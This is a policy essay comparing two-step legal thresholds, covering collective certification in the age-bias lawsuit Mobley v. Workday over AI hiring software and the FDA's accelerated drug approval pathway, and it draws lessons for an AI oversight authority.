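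In 1989 the Supreme Court held in *Hoffmann-La Roche v. Sperling*, an age discrimination case, that trial judges may oversee the notice sent to potential members. The Court wanted people to have accurate and timely information to decide whether to join, and it warned judges to stay neutral on the merits. It did not settle how much evidence a judge needs before sending the notice.

The leading case in California and other western states is *Campbell v. City of Los Angeles*, decided in 2018 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for that region. At step one, the workers ask for preliminary certification. The judge mainly reads the complaint, sometimes with a few sworn statements, and applies a standard "loosely akin to a plausibility standard". If the allegations plausibly describe workers who are alike in a way that matters to their claims, notice goes out.

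Step two comes at or after the end of discovery, the period in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. The employer can then move for decertification. The judge examines the evidence much as on a motion for partial summary judgment, which tests whether the evidence on an issue is strong enough to need a trial. If the group fails, its members have to proceed individually. In *Campbell*, a collective of police officers claiming unpaid overtime failed at this step, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the decertification.

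### The claims against Workday

The best-known AI case to follow this procedure is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company on 21 February 2023, alleging that its AI screening discriminated by race, age and disability. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 and got none of them.

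The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 because Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday was the kind of organisation the discrimination laws cover, or identified a specific practice that caused a disparity. In July 2024 she let part of his amended complaint proceed. She rejected the claims of intentional discrimination and the theory that Workday was an employment agency, but allowed claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, whether or not anyone intends it. She reasoned that Workday was the employers' agent because they had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to its tools.

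Lin relied on the number and timing of the rejections, some of which had arrived outside business hours and within an hour of the application. She found that this, together with the allegation that Workday had trained its systems on biased data, was enough for a plausible inference that the software was rejecting Mobley for something other than his qualifications.

A long run of rejections is fairly weak evidence of bias. If each application has a 2% chance of success without discrimination, and the outcomes are independent, someone who sends 100 applications has a 13% chance of being rejected every time. If biased software halved the chance of success to 1%, the chance of 100 rejections would be 37%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. The ratio should be even lower because people with long runs of rejections are the most likely to sue. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests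 that software sent it, but not that the software counted age against the applicant. Evidence of this strength can still meet the plausibility standard, which is low.

### The order of 16 May 2025

In February 2025 Mobley asked for preliminary certification of the age claim alone. *Plaintiff Derek L. Mobley's Notice of Motion and Motion for Conditional Certification* relied on his allegations and on sworn statements from four people over 40 who had already opted in. They had sent hundreds of applications through Workday with almost no success, and each had received at least one automated rejection for a job whose requirements they said they met. Workday answered with extracts from the plaintiffs' depositions, four written answers to questions and one declaration. It argued that applicants were "dissimilar in virtually all the ways that matter", according to Mealey's *Workday Says AI-Hiring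 Suit Inappropriate For Collective Action* (2025).

Lin granted the motion in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The collective consists of people aged 40 and over who applied for jobs through Workday's platform from 24 September 2020 onwards and were "denied employment recommendations". She gave that phrase three conditions:

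1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
2. The result was not a recommendation to hire.
3. The employer received the result, or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

Workday had argued that the collective had no members, because its software does not recommend anyone. Lin pointed to Workday's website, which advertised "job recommendations", and to a feature called Candidate Skills Match, which compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. An applicant with a low score could count as having been denied a recommendation, even if a person at the employer made the final decision. Lin left the parties to work out exactly who qualified.

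Workday also objected that employers choose whether to turn on the AI features. Lin replied that her definition already excluded applicants to employers that had not turned them on. It also excluded applicants screened only on criteria the employer had chosen, since Workday would then be no more responsible than the maker of a spreadsheet.

Lin accepted that differences in applicants' qualifications and success rates could matter later, especially for damages. But whether the system as a whole disadvantages older applicants has the same answer for all of them. She reasoned that the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, which a person can suffer without being the best candidate.

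Workday's final objection was that notice could invite hundreds of millions of people to sue, since it calculated that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period. Lin answered that a company cannot avoid notice just because the alleged discrimination is widespread. That is right as far as the claims go, but it does not settle how large a burden a court should impose before anyone has tested them. KEYT reported that a Workday spokesperson called the order a "preliminary, procedural ruling" that relied on allegations rather than evidence, which accurately describes step one.

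### From notice to the motion to decertify

In July 2025 Lin ruled that the collective also covered people whom HiredScore's AI features had scored, ranked or screened. Workday argued that it had acquired HiredScore later and that the product used different algorithms. Lin deferred those arguments to the decertification stage.

In the *Order re Opt-In Plan* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Lin then set out how people could join. Applicants would first list the employers they had applied to through Workday. An outside administrator would compare each list with Workday's list of employers that had used the AI features, and only people with a match could opt in. Finally, the parties would seek records from those employers to learn how the AI had treated each applicant. Lin warned applicants that they might still be dismissed, and she put the burden on the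 plaintiffs to show at final certification that the AI had not recommended them.

The court approved the notice plan on 2 December 2025, and people had until 7 March 2026 to opt in, according to the plaintiffs' law firms, Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks (2026). The plaintiffs had to pay for the notice, which went out on social media rather than Workday's platform, but the two sides split most of the administrator's costs.

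Meanwhile, Workday challenged the legal basis of the age claim, arguing that the ADEA protects employees but not job applicants from disparate impact. HR Dive notes that the full Seventh and Eleventh Circuits had agreed with that reading. Lin rejected it in March 2026. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in July she refused to allow an immediate appeal because it would not bring the case materially closer to its end. The issue could still defeat the whole age claim later, regardless of the evidence about the AI.

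In June 2026 Lin allowed most of the plaintiffs' recent amendments and rejected Workday's argument that California's discrimination laws cannot apply when the company screens people outside the state, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The plaintiffs then also sought class certification, which would cover people who never opted in.

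On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed that request and moved to decertify the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings. They contain the company's arguments, and the court has made no findings on them:

- For the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, Workday argues, "there is no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them.
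- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery do not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.
- The plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.
- Two different companies built the three features in dispute and trained them on different data, and each employer configures them for itself.

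The lack of evidence about individual applicants was foreseeable. The administrator checked only whether an employer had used the AI features, so a match did not mean that the AI had processed that person's application. The employers' records were supposed to show whether it had. If they have not, Workday has a strong argument, since the plaintiffs bear the burden.

The lack of age data could do even more damage. To show a disparate impact, the plaintiffs must compare how the software treated older and younger applicants. In 2025, Lin thought that graduation years and work histories could often stand in for age. If the parties never obtained usable data of that kind, the plaintiffs may be unable to prove a disparity even if one exists, and the question will remain unresolved.

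Workday's comparison of employers is less persuasive. People joined this lawsuit largely because employers had rejected or ignored them, so they would report rejection and silence from employers with and without the features, whether or not the AI was biased. A proper comparison would need the success rates of older and younger applicants at both sets of employers.

Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If that date holds, the hearing will come 662 days after the preliminary certification and a little over four years after Mobley sued. The motion to decertify was still pending on 25 November 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

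### Should the standard rise with the evidence?

The parties had already exchanged some evidence when Mobley asked for preliminary certification, so Workday argued that he should have to prove more than a plaintiff who asks before any discovery. Lin understood this as a sliding scale, in which the burden of proof grows as discovery proceeds, and refused to apply one. She thought that judges could not apply it consistently, that it would encourage the parties to handle evidence tactically, and that it conflicted with *Campbell*.

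On consistency, she asked how much weight a judge should give an employer's evidence after 20% of discovery, and what a plaintiff should have to prove after 90%. Often, as in this case, the parties disagree on how much discovery remains. This is a good objection to a standard tied to the amount of discovery, but a weaker one if the judge asks how strongly the available evidence supports each side, as an analyst does when updating a likelihood ratio after every observation. Judges also weigh incomplete evidence when they decide on a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds until trial.

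However, the analyst's method assumes that nobody has picked the observations, but in a lawsuit each side influences what the other sees and when. Lin feared that a party would hold back critical evidence until after preliminary certification to win an early and perhaps decisive battle. A defendant could also negotiate a longer period of discovery before the plaintiffs' motion and then use its length as a reason to demand more proof. She wrote that Workday had done this when it proposed a schedule for the case.

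This is her best reason. Plaintiffs, too, could exploit a sliding scale by filing their motion before collecting evidence that might hurt them. Under a fixed standard, neither side gains much at step one by speeding up or slowing down the exchange of evidence.

A fixed standard, however, only moves the reward for withholding evidence to step two, where the plaintiffs bear the burden of proof and missing records count against them. A company that kept poor records, or released them late, would be better off than one that kept good records showing a problem. The judge can penalise a party for hiding evidence only after finding out about it.

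Under the fixed standard, a judge may also have to ignore good evidence. Many courts disregard an employer's competing declarations at step one. Suppose complete system logs, which the plaintiffs do not dispute, show that nine-tenths of the employers never switched the AI on. Sending notice to all their applicants would be wasteful. Courts could allow an exception for complete, undisputed records without estimating what percentage of discovery had taken place.

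Such an exception would not have helped Workday in May 2025, when it offered only one declaration and a few written answers. Lin's opt-in plan also achieved part of the same result by using Workday's list of employers to screen people out before they joined. She kept the standard of proof low but used better evidence to narrow the action, which seems preferable to raising the standard.

### The rival standards

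Other appeals courts have abandoned the lenient first step.

| Appeals court | Decision | What workers need before notice goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth Circuit | *Campbell* (2018) | Plausible allegations that they are similarly situated |
| Fifth Circuit | *Swales* (2021) | Enough evidence for the judge to decide that they are |
| Sixth Circuit | *Clark* (2023) | A "strong likelihood" that they are |
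| Seventh Circuit | *Richards* (2025) | Some evidence, and a material factual dispute about whether they are |

In *Swales v. KLLM Transport*, truck drivers claimed that a haulage company had wrongly treated them as independent contractors. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, told trial judges to identify at the outset which facts bear on similarity, order discovery on those facts, and decide whether the workers are similar enough before sending notice. This largely merges the two steps into one. In *Clark v. A&L Homecare*, a case about home-care workers' pay, the Sixth Circuit kept an early decision but raised the standard to a "strong likelihood" of similarity, a test it took from the law on preliminary injunctions.

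*Richards v. Eli Lilly*, decided on 5 August 2025, is closer to Mobley's case because it too concerned age discrimination. An employee claimed that the drug company had favoured younger people for promotion. Maatman, Garippo and Schaller explain in *The Seventh Circuit Raises The Bar For Conditional Certification Under The FLSA* that the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, set aside the trial judge's preliminary certification. According to the law firm Vedder Price, the court rejected the traditional method and the Fifth and Sixth Circuits' alternatives because it found all three impractical and inflexible.

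Under *Richards v. Eli Lilly*, workers must offer some evidence of a common unlawful practice, and the judge must also consider the employer's evidence. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had urged the court to adopt a stricter rule that would make the named plaintiffs prove similarity before anyone received notice, according to its page on the case.

Once there is a genuine dispute, the judge can choose how to resolve it. Ogletree Deakins, another law firm, explains that the two-step approach remains available when workers who have not yet received notice probably hold the necessary evidence. Otherwise the judge may order quick, limited discovery and settle the dispute first.

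This distinction is sensible because early notice is more useful when it brings in evidence for the second step. In *Mobley*, Workday and the applicants each held some of the evidence. Workday knew which employers had enabled its AI, so a judge could have spent a few months establishing that before any notice went out. But only the applicants could easily list everywhere they had applied, and the court needed notice to reach them.

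Because the approach is flexible, two judges in Chicago with similar cases may now choose different procedures, and lawyers will argue over who holds the evidence. Lin feared much the same inconsistency from a sliding scale. The stricter rules of the Fifth and Sixth Circuits are more predictable for employers, but workers who have not heard of the case may be losing their claims while the parties argue about similarity.

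The Ninth Circuit's approach is still being challenged. In autumn 2026 Aya Healthcare, a travel-nursing agency, asked the court to undo an order that 400,000 workers be notified before a decision on whether their claims belong in private arbitration. According to Law360's *Aya Health Tells 9th Circ. It Needn't Seek Suits Against Itself*, the company argues that the order in effect forces it to solicit lawsuits against itself. If most of those workers signed valid arbitration agreements, the notice will have gone to many people who cannot join the suit.

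### How many groups survive the second step

Duane Morris and Seyfarth Shaw, two law firms that defend employers, have published yearly counts of rulings on collective actions. By their counts, judges in recent years have granted roughly three-quarters to four-fifths of first-step motions. Employers won around half of the later rulings on decertification, but there were far fewer of those.

Decertification rulings alone don't show what share of preliminary certifications are false alarms, because many cases settle between the two steps, before anyone learns whether the group would have survived. Suppose judges grant notice in 100 cases, 20 of them reach a ruling on decertification, and employers win 10. Employers have won half of the rulings, but the failure rate across all 100 cases could be anywhere from 10%, if every one of the other 80 groups would have survived, to 90%, if none would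 have.

The settled cases probably differ from the rest, but it is hard to tell in which direction. An employer that expects to lose at step two has good reason to settle first, which would leave the weaker groups to be decertified and make the method look worse than it is. An employer facing a weak group may pay a modest sum to avoid the expense of discovery, which would make the method look better than it is. An AI authority could avoid this gap in its record by finishing its second-stage assessment even when a company has agreed to change its product.

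### Whether notice alone forces settlements

Critics of the lenient first step say that its consequences are much more serious than they appear. Barnes & Thornburg, which advises employers, accepts that notice creates no legal class, but points out that a larger group raises the cost of the case and the potential liability. In *Seventh Circuit Establishes New Standard for FLSA Conditional Collective Certification*, Foley & Lardner welcomes *Richards* partly because it may reduce "artificially inflated settlements". If an employer settles before step two, the provisional decision becomes the final one because the court never applies the stricter standard.

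The Supreme Court held in *Genesis Healthcare v. Symczyk* (2013) that the "sole consequence" of preliminary certification is court-approved written notice. Workers who respond to the notice become individual parties to the suit. At that stage no court has found the employer liable, and the employer can still contest every claim.

Some of the pressure is also legitimate. If each worker in a case has a claim worth $10,000 and the employer has a 10% chance of losing, its expected liability is $5,000 with five plaintiffs and $15 million with 15,000. An employer that settles for $15 million has paid what the claims were worth at those odds, and it would have escaped most of that cost only because the other workers did not know about the case. The objection is stronger for the part of the payment unrelated to the merits. If fighting on would cost another $5 million in legal fees, a rational employer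 would pay up to $20 million to settle, and it would pay up to $5 million even if it was sure to win.

The number of people who respond also matters. Workday warned of hundreds of millions of potential plaintiffs, and a little over 15,000 joined. Even if only 100 million people had been eligible, about one in 6,700 joined. Still, 15,000 people who applied to hundreds of employers can generate a great deal of expensive discovery.

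Workday has not settled in the 18 months since the order, though one large company's resistance is weak evidence of what a small firm would do. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing, an employment lawyer outside the case, guesses that Workday wants to narrow the issues so that it can settle before the case sets a precedent that harms its business. If so, the main pressure on Workday comes from the risk of that precedent, which existed before any notice went out.

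Limitation periods are the best argument for early notice, but the argument is stronger in some cases than in others. In a wage case, a year's delay can eliminate a year of back pay for everyone who has not yet joined. The effect of delay was less clear in *Mobley*, where Lin's August 2025 order left the parties to discuss whether Workday would challenge late claims, or whether Mobley's own filing date would protect the people who joined him. If his date protects them, they lose much less by waiting, and a few months of discovery before notice would have been easier to justify.

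Notice therefore has greater consequences than its formal description suggests, and a judge should count the added legal costs when deciding how much evidence to require. But a stricter first step would shut out workers whose employer holds the evidence they need. Reaching the second step sooner would reduce the pressure without excluding those workers. Once the *Mobley* collective had preliminary certification, it would not end automatically if the second-stage evidence failed to appear. Workday had to file a motion to end it, even though the plaintiffs bore the burden of proof. Both sides would have had a reason to produce the records quickly if the court had set a date for the second decision and the collective ended then unless the plaintiffs had met their burden. Such a rule would also need a safeguard against an employer that delayed until the date passed.

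### Similarity and harm

At step one, Lin asked whether the applicants had enough in common for a court to hear their claims together, not whether Workday's AI had harmed any of them. In an earlier ruling, she had considered whether the discrimination claim was plausible. The decertification motion is again mostly about what the applicants have in common, although evidence about how the software works bears on both that question and whether it caused harm. If Lin keeps the collective together, a jury could still find that the software treats older people fairly, and all 15,000 members would lose. She could also break up the collective even if the software is biased, because too few members can show that the AI processed their applications.

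An authority investigating AI incidents faces a similar preliminary question when it decides whether 50 complaints about a chatbot concern one fault or many. It makes sense to group the complaints if they involve the same model and the same kind of answer. A low standard is reasonable here because the decision only determines how the authority organises its inquiry. For the same reason, the courts' low standard is not a precedent for taking a chatbot off the market.

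Preliminary certification did not restrict employers' use of Workday's software. To stop a company from using a product during a case, plaintiffs generally need a preliminary injunction. To get one, they must show that they are likely to win on the merits and likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The judge must also weigh the public interest and the hardship to the company.

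## The FDA's accelerated approval

Since 1992 the FDA has let companies sell some drugs before anyone knows whether they help patients live longer or feel better. To qualify for this accelerated approval, a drug must treat a serious or life-threatening disease and offer an advantage over existing treatments. The company must show that the drug improves a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that should predict a benefit which takes longer to observe. It then runs a confirmatory trial to find out whether the benefit is real. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds and can withdraw it if the trial fails.

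Accelerated approval is a staged threshold, but the FDA uses early evidence of benefit to admit a product, whereas an AI authority would use early evidence of harm to restrain one. The possible errors also differ. If the FDA acts too readily, patients take a useless drug, and if it waits too long, people die who could have had an effective one. The share of these drugs that prove effective therefore doesn't indicate how often early warnings of AI harm will prove correct. The pathway is more useful as a thirty-year record of what happens after an authority makes a provisional decision.

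### AIDS and the 1992 rule

For several years AZT was the only antiviral drug that American doctors could prescribe for AIDS, and many patients could not tolerate it or got worse while taking it. Trials that counted deaths took years, while trials that counted CD4 cells, the white blood cells that HIV destroys, were much quicker. In 1991 the FDA approved a second drug, ddI, because CD4 counts rose slightly in people who took it and kept falling in people on AZT. According to *TAG at 20 Part II*, a history by the AIDS activists of Treatment Action Group, the approval came before the final results showed whether the rise predicted any actual benefit.

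In 1992 the FDA's advisers reviewed how patients had fared and voted 7–2 in favour of ddI, BioWorld reported, affirming the view they had formed from CD4 counts the previous July. An early-access programme that began in 1989 had given ddI to 16,000 people outside the main trials. Looking back in *Access Versus Answers*, the activists thought that a much larger trial would have taken six months instead of three years to settle whether ddI helped patients.

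The FDA turned the precedent into a regulation, *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval*, published on 11 December 1992. The regulation allowed the agency to approve a drug based on a surrogate endpoint that was "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit. The agency expected that confirmatory trials would usually be under way at the time of approval. It could withdraw approval through an expedited procedure if the trial failed to verify the benefit or the company did not pursue the trial with due diligence.

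One commenter suggested calling accelerated approval "conditional approval". The FDA declined, saying that the drugs would meet the same legal standard as any others. It argued that the law required well-controlled studies showing that a drug had an effect, but did not specify which effect. Another commenter objected that the rule let belief take the place of evidence. The agency and this second commenter each had a point, because the approval rests on two claims. A company can prove beyond reasonable doubt that its drug shrinks tumours, but whether shrinking them helps patients remains a judgment. Evidence about AI often has the same structure. Testers may show conclusively that a model gives instructions for making a toxin, but still have to guess whether anyone will use them.

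The choice of name also had practical consequences. The FDA said that because the drugs met the ordinary standard, public and private insurers should be able to pay for them as usual. The first stage of accelerated approval is therefore a substantial step, since it puts a drug on the national market at whatever price the company sets.

### How surrogates mislead

In 1992, the FDA gave two reasons for caution. A surrogate may have no causal connection with the outcome that matters, or the drug may do more harm and less good than a small, short trial would show. Its example was the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign of danger, so doctors had given patients drugs to suppress them. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, but patients who took them died at a higher rate than those who did not.

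The FDA approves most cancer drugs on this pathway based on their response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. Tumours seldom shrink by themselves, so a company can measure this without a comparison group. Survival is much harder to interpret without one, because patients differ so much in how long they would have lived anyway. Another common surrogate is progression-free survival, the time until the disease gets worse or the patient dies. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) describe the association between such measures and the length or quality of life as weak to moderate in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*.

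Companies rely on surrogates for other diseases too. Craven (2025), in *Study*, reports on a review of 50 non-cancer products that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2024, most of them on surrogate evidence. Many of the confirmatory trials also used surrogates, according to AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate Endpoints in FDA Accelerated Approvals*. Such a trial can show that the first result was not due to chance, but it leaves the link between the surrogate and the benefit as uncertain as before.

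### What became of the cancer drugs

Cancer drugs account for more than 80% of accelerated approvals. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 indications, or approved uses, of which one drug may have several. All received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017 and had more than five years of follow-up. In confirmatory trials, the drugs improved survival or quality of life for 20 indications and did not for 19; the other seven had no results yet. The FDA had converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, at least nine of them without evidence of longer survival or better quality of life.

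*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers approvals from the start of the programme. The table compares its results with those of Naci and colleagues, who studied approvals from 2012 to 2020.

| Study | Indications | Converted | Withdrawn | Still provisional | Conversions with evidence of longer survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
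| Liu and colleagues | 46 (2013–2017) | 63% | 22% | 15% | 19 of 48 (approvals from 2013 to 2023) |
| Naci and colleagues | 90 (2012–2020) | 57% | 18% | 26% | 25 of 51 |
| Tibau and colleagues | 166 (1992–2022) | 61% | 18% | 20% | 34 of 102 |

Between half and two-thirds of conversions therefore came without evidence that patients lived longer. The drugs may still have helped, because some trials were too short to measure survival and a drug can improve patients' quality of life without extending it. Only 35 of the 102 confirmatory trials in the longest study reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement. Tibau and colleagues graded the trials on a European scale that also takes account of side effects and quality of life. Of the trials they could grade, 47% showed a high benefit and 23% a low one.

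The more serious problem is that conversion ends the FDA's best opportunity to find out whether a drug has clinical benefit. Edward Cliff, the 2024 study's senior author, said in AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) that after conversion the agency finds it harder to get further trials finished and to withdraw the drug. Seven of the study's 48 conversions rested on tumour response, the same kind of evidence that usually justifies the provisional approval, so the second-stage threshold in those cases was hardly higher than the first.

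Tibau and colleagues found that conversion to regular approval took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal took 3.8. Drugs that lengthened survival reached regular approval in 2.2 years, against 3.7 for the rest. A long wait for results is therefore a bad sign, and they advise patients and doctors to treat it as one. Liu and colleagues found that the time to withdrawal had fallen from 9.9 years to 3.6. Part of this drop is due to when they counted, because a drug approved in 2017 could not yet have been on the market for 9.9 years.

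Information available at approval also helps predict whether an indication will be withdrawn. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) found that the odds of withdrawal were 4.6 times as high if the early trial had shown only a low benefit on the European scale. The odds were about a quarter as high for drugs that target a particular genetic fault. Of 31 withdrawals, 12 followed a lack of benefit, 10 followed concerns about safety or efficacy, and 9 followed a failure to provide confirmatory data.

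Confirmatory data are still often missing. Of 67 American cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation, 18 had passed the deadline for their trials, according to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (2026). The process can be slow even when a trial finishes. Zepzelca, a drug for small cell lung cancer, got accelerated approval in June 2020. Attobrah (2026), in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*, reports that the FDA withdrew that approval on 30 September 2026, after the confirmatory trial failed to show longer survival. The drug stays on sale for another use, combined with a second medicine.

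Critics of weak surrogates should worry at least as much about drugs that never go through accelerated approval. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports that over the past two decades, most approvals of cancer drugs for adults were regular approvals that extended a drug to a new use on surrogate evidence. Regular approval does not have accelerated approval's built-in second decision, so tightening accelerated approval could backfire if it pushed more companies towards regular approval on surrogate evidence.

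### Makena

Doctors prescribed Makena, a weekly hormone injection, to women who had already had one premature baby, to try to prevent another premature birth. The FDA approved it in February 2011 based on a trial in 463 women. Of those who received the hormone, 36% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those who received a placebo. Early birth was a stand-in for the outcomes that matter most, the baby's death or lasting illness. The confirmatory trial enrolled 1,708 women. About 11% in each group gave birth before 35 weeks, and the babies in the treated group were no healthier.

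The company announced those results in March 2019. That October the FDA's advisers voted 9–7 for withdrawal, and a year later the agency's drug centre formally proposed it. AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* describes the petitions, appeals and requests for extensions over the next two and a half years. The advisers voted 14–1 against the drug in October 2022, and the FDA withdrew its approval in April 2023. The process from formal proposal to withdrawal took more than four times as long as the 207-day review that led to Makena's approval.

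That dispute is the best-known part of the story, but it took up only 30 of the 146 months that Makena was on the market. The FDA took 19 months after the trial results to propose withdrawal, and the other 97 months were spent waiting for those results. The trial had begun in 2009, before the approval. It was the approval's only safeguard, but the approval slowed it down, because American women had little reason to accept a one-in-three chance of a placebo when their doctors could prescribe the drug. As a result, about three-quarters of the participants came from other countries, which gave the manufacturer grounds to argue that the results did not apply to Americans, who were at higher risk.

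### Imatinib

Chronic myeloid leukaemia begins when two chromosomes swap pieces and create a gene that makes white blood cells multiply. Imatinib, sold as Gleevec, blocks the protein that this gene produces. The FDA gave it accelerated approval on 10 May 2001, less than three months after its maker applied. The evidence came from three trials without comparison groups, in about 1,000 patients. Among those whose disease had resisted the standard drug, interferon, about half lost most or all of the cells that carried the abnormal chromosome.

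The FDA converted imatinib's accelerated approval to regular approval in December 2003. By then, a trial of 1,106 newly diagnosed patients, all enrolled before the drug went on sale, had shown that imatinib controlled the disease far better than interferon did. About 83% of those who started on imatinib were alive ten years later. Before imatinib, patients lived for a median of five to seven years. Naci and colleagues cite the drug as a case where early access substantially improved survival.

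On the figures above, a researcher who accepts only a statistically significant difference between randomised groups would still count imatinib, one of the pathway's greatest successes, as unproven. About two-thirds of the patients assigned to interferon switched to imatinib once they could, so the trial never gave a clean comparison of survival.

Imatinib's surrogate measured the disease itself, since the abnormal cells are what kill the patient, whereas Makena's was preterm birth, and a birth at 36 weeks usually ends with a healthy child. Imatinib's manufacturer had also finished recruiting for its large trial before patients could get the drug outside the trial.

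### What early access was worth

Naci and colleagues made the most complete attempt to add up the gains and losses. They estimated that 178,708 people on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, used cancer drugs while the drugs' approval was provisional. By the end of 2022, these patients had gained an estimated 76,164 years of life compared with having to wait for a final decision. Three of the 90 approved uses, all for melanoma or lung cancer, produced 68% of that gain, while 41 added nothing and four appear to have shortened lives.

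The pathway can be worthwhile despite a low success rate, because a few large gains can outweigh many failures. But the patients whose drugs failed still had side effects, gave up other treatments, and took drugs with a shorter safety record than usual. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* cites earlier research in which drugs from the FDA's expedited pathways needed safety actions after approval more often than other drugs did. About 17% of the Medicare patients took a drug for a use that the FDA later withdrew.

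Medicare paid $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. American health economists usually regard $100,000 to $150,000 as good value. The cost per year of life gained ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer. The study may understate the benefits because it counted no gain where survival data were missing and excluded improvements in quality of life.

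Much of the difference comes from timing. Breast cancer indications that lengthened life reached a final decision after an average of 16.3 months. Those that did not took 36.4 months, so patients had early access to this second group for more than twice as long.

The cost formula used earlier for AI restrictions shows how much this matters. Suppose that a month of early access to an effective drug does three times as much good as a month on a useless one does harm. If both kinds of drug waited equally long for a final decision, early approval would be worthwhile whenever the chance that the drug works exceeded 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. With the breast cancer timings, the threshold rises to

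36.4 / (36.4 + 3 × 16.3) ≈ 43%.

In the whole sample, 27 of the 90 indications lengthened survival and 33 had unknown effects, so the true success rate is between 30% and 67%. On these assumptions, the pathway would be clearly worthwhile if the FDA removed failed drugs as fast as it confirmed good ones, because the threshold would be 25%, which is below that entire range. At the slower pace, the threshold is 43%, which falls inside the range, so whether the pathway is worthwhile is debatable. The case for a lenient first stage therefore depends on the second stage following quickly.

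Patients with the same facts can also reasonably disagree about whether to take a drug before its benefit is confirmed. Someone with advanced cancer and no other treatment may prefer to take a drug with an even chance of working now than wait three years for a certain answer. Naci and colleagues note that many others want to be sure a drug works before they take it. Accelerated approval can serve both groups, but only if doctors tell patients which kind of approval a drug has.

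### The 2022 reform

Congress changed the law in December 2022, a few months before the Makena dispute ended. Under the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, the FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. It must set the conditions for any trial it requires by the date of approval, and these can include enrolment targets and a completion date. If it decides that no trial is necessary, it must publish its reasons.

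Withdrawal now follows a shorter list of steps. The FDA must give the company notice, an explanation, a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate, and a chance to appeal in writing. It must also invite public comments and publish a response. The company can ask for an advisory committee, unless one has already advised on the withdrawal. The grounds for withdrawal are mostly those of 1992. The FDA could always remove a drug whose maker neglected its trial, as FDA Law Blog's *When Is a Confirmatory Trial Underway or Conducted with Due Diligence* (2025) points out, but it had no quick way to do so.

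The FDA then issued draft guidance on how it would use these powers. It "generally intends" to require that confirmatory trials be under way before approval, according to a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval* (2025). Sava (2025) lists three tests for whether a trial is under way: it must have a target completion date, the company must have made real progress, and patients must have begun to enrol.

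Tibau, Hwang and colleagues found that conversion to regular approval took a median of 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at accelerated approval, and 5.6 years when it was not. The benefit of an early start is smaller than that 2.8-year gap suggests. They measured from the date of accelerated approval, so a trial with a head start would finish sooner by that measure even if it took just as long. Companies may also start trials early for the drugs they believe in most. And if the new rule merely delays approval until the first patients enrol, it shortens the period of uncertainty partly by making everyone wait for the drug, though that may be a good exchange.

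Makena would have passed an "under way" test, since its trial had been running for more than a year. An enrolment target would have been more useful, because if the FDA had required most patients to join the trial before approval, it would have had its answer years earlier, as it did with imatinib.

Under the reform, an accelerated approval still has no expiry date. It stands until the FDA acts to remove it, even if the trial never finishes. The European Union's equivalent, a conditional marketing authorisation, lasts for one year and lapses unless the company applies to renew it.

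The agency can still refuse at the first stage. In September 2026, Merck and Daiichi Sankyo stopped seeking accelerated approval for a lung cancer drug after the FDA indicated that their data would not support it (Fidler, 2026, *Merck, Daiichi end plans to seek speedy approval of lung cancer ADC*).

### When no trial is possible

Some genetic diseases affect so few people that nobody could run a confirmatory trial. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby whose liver could not clear ammonia from his blood. They used a gene-editing therapy that they had designed for his mutation, and it is possible that no other patient will ever need it.

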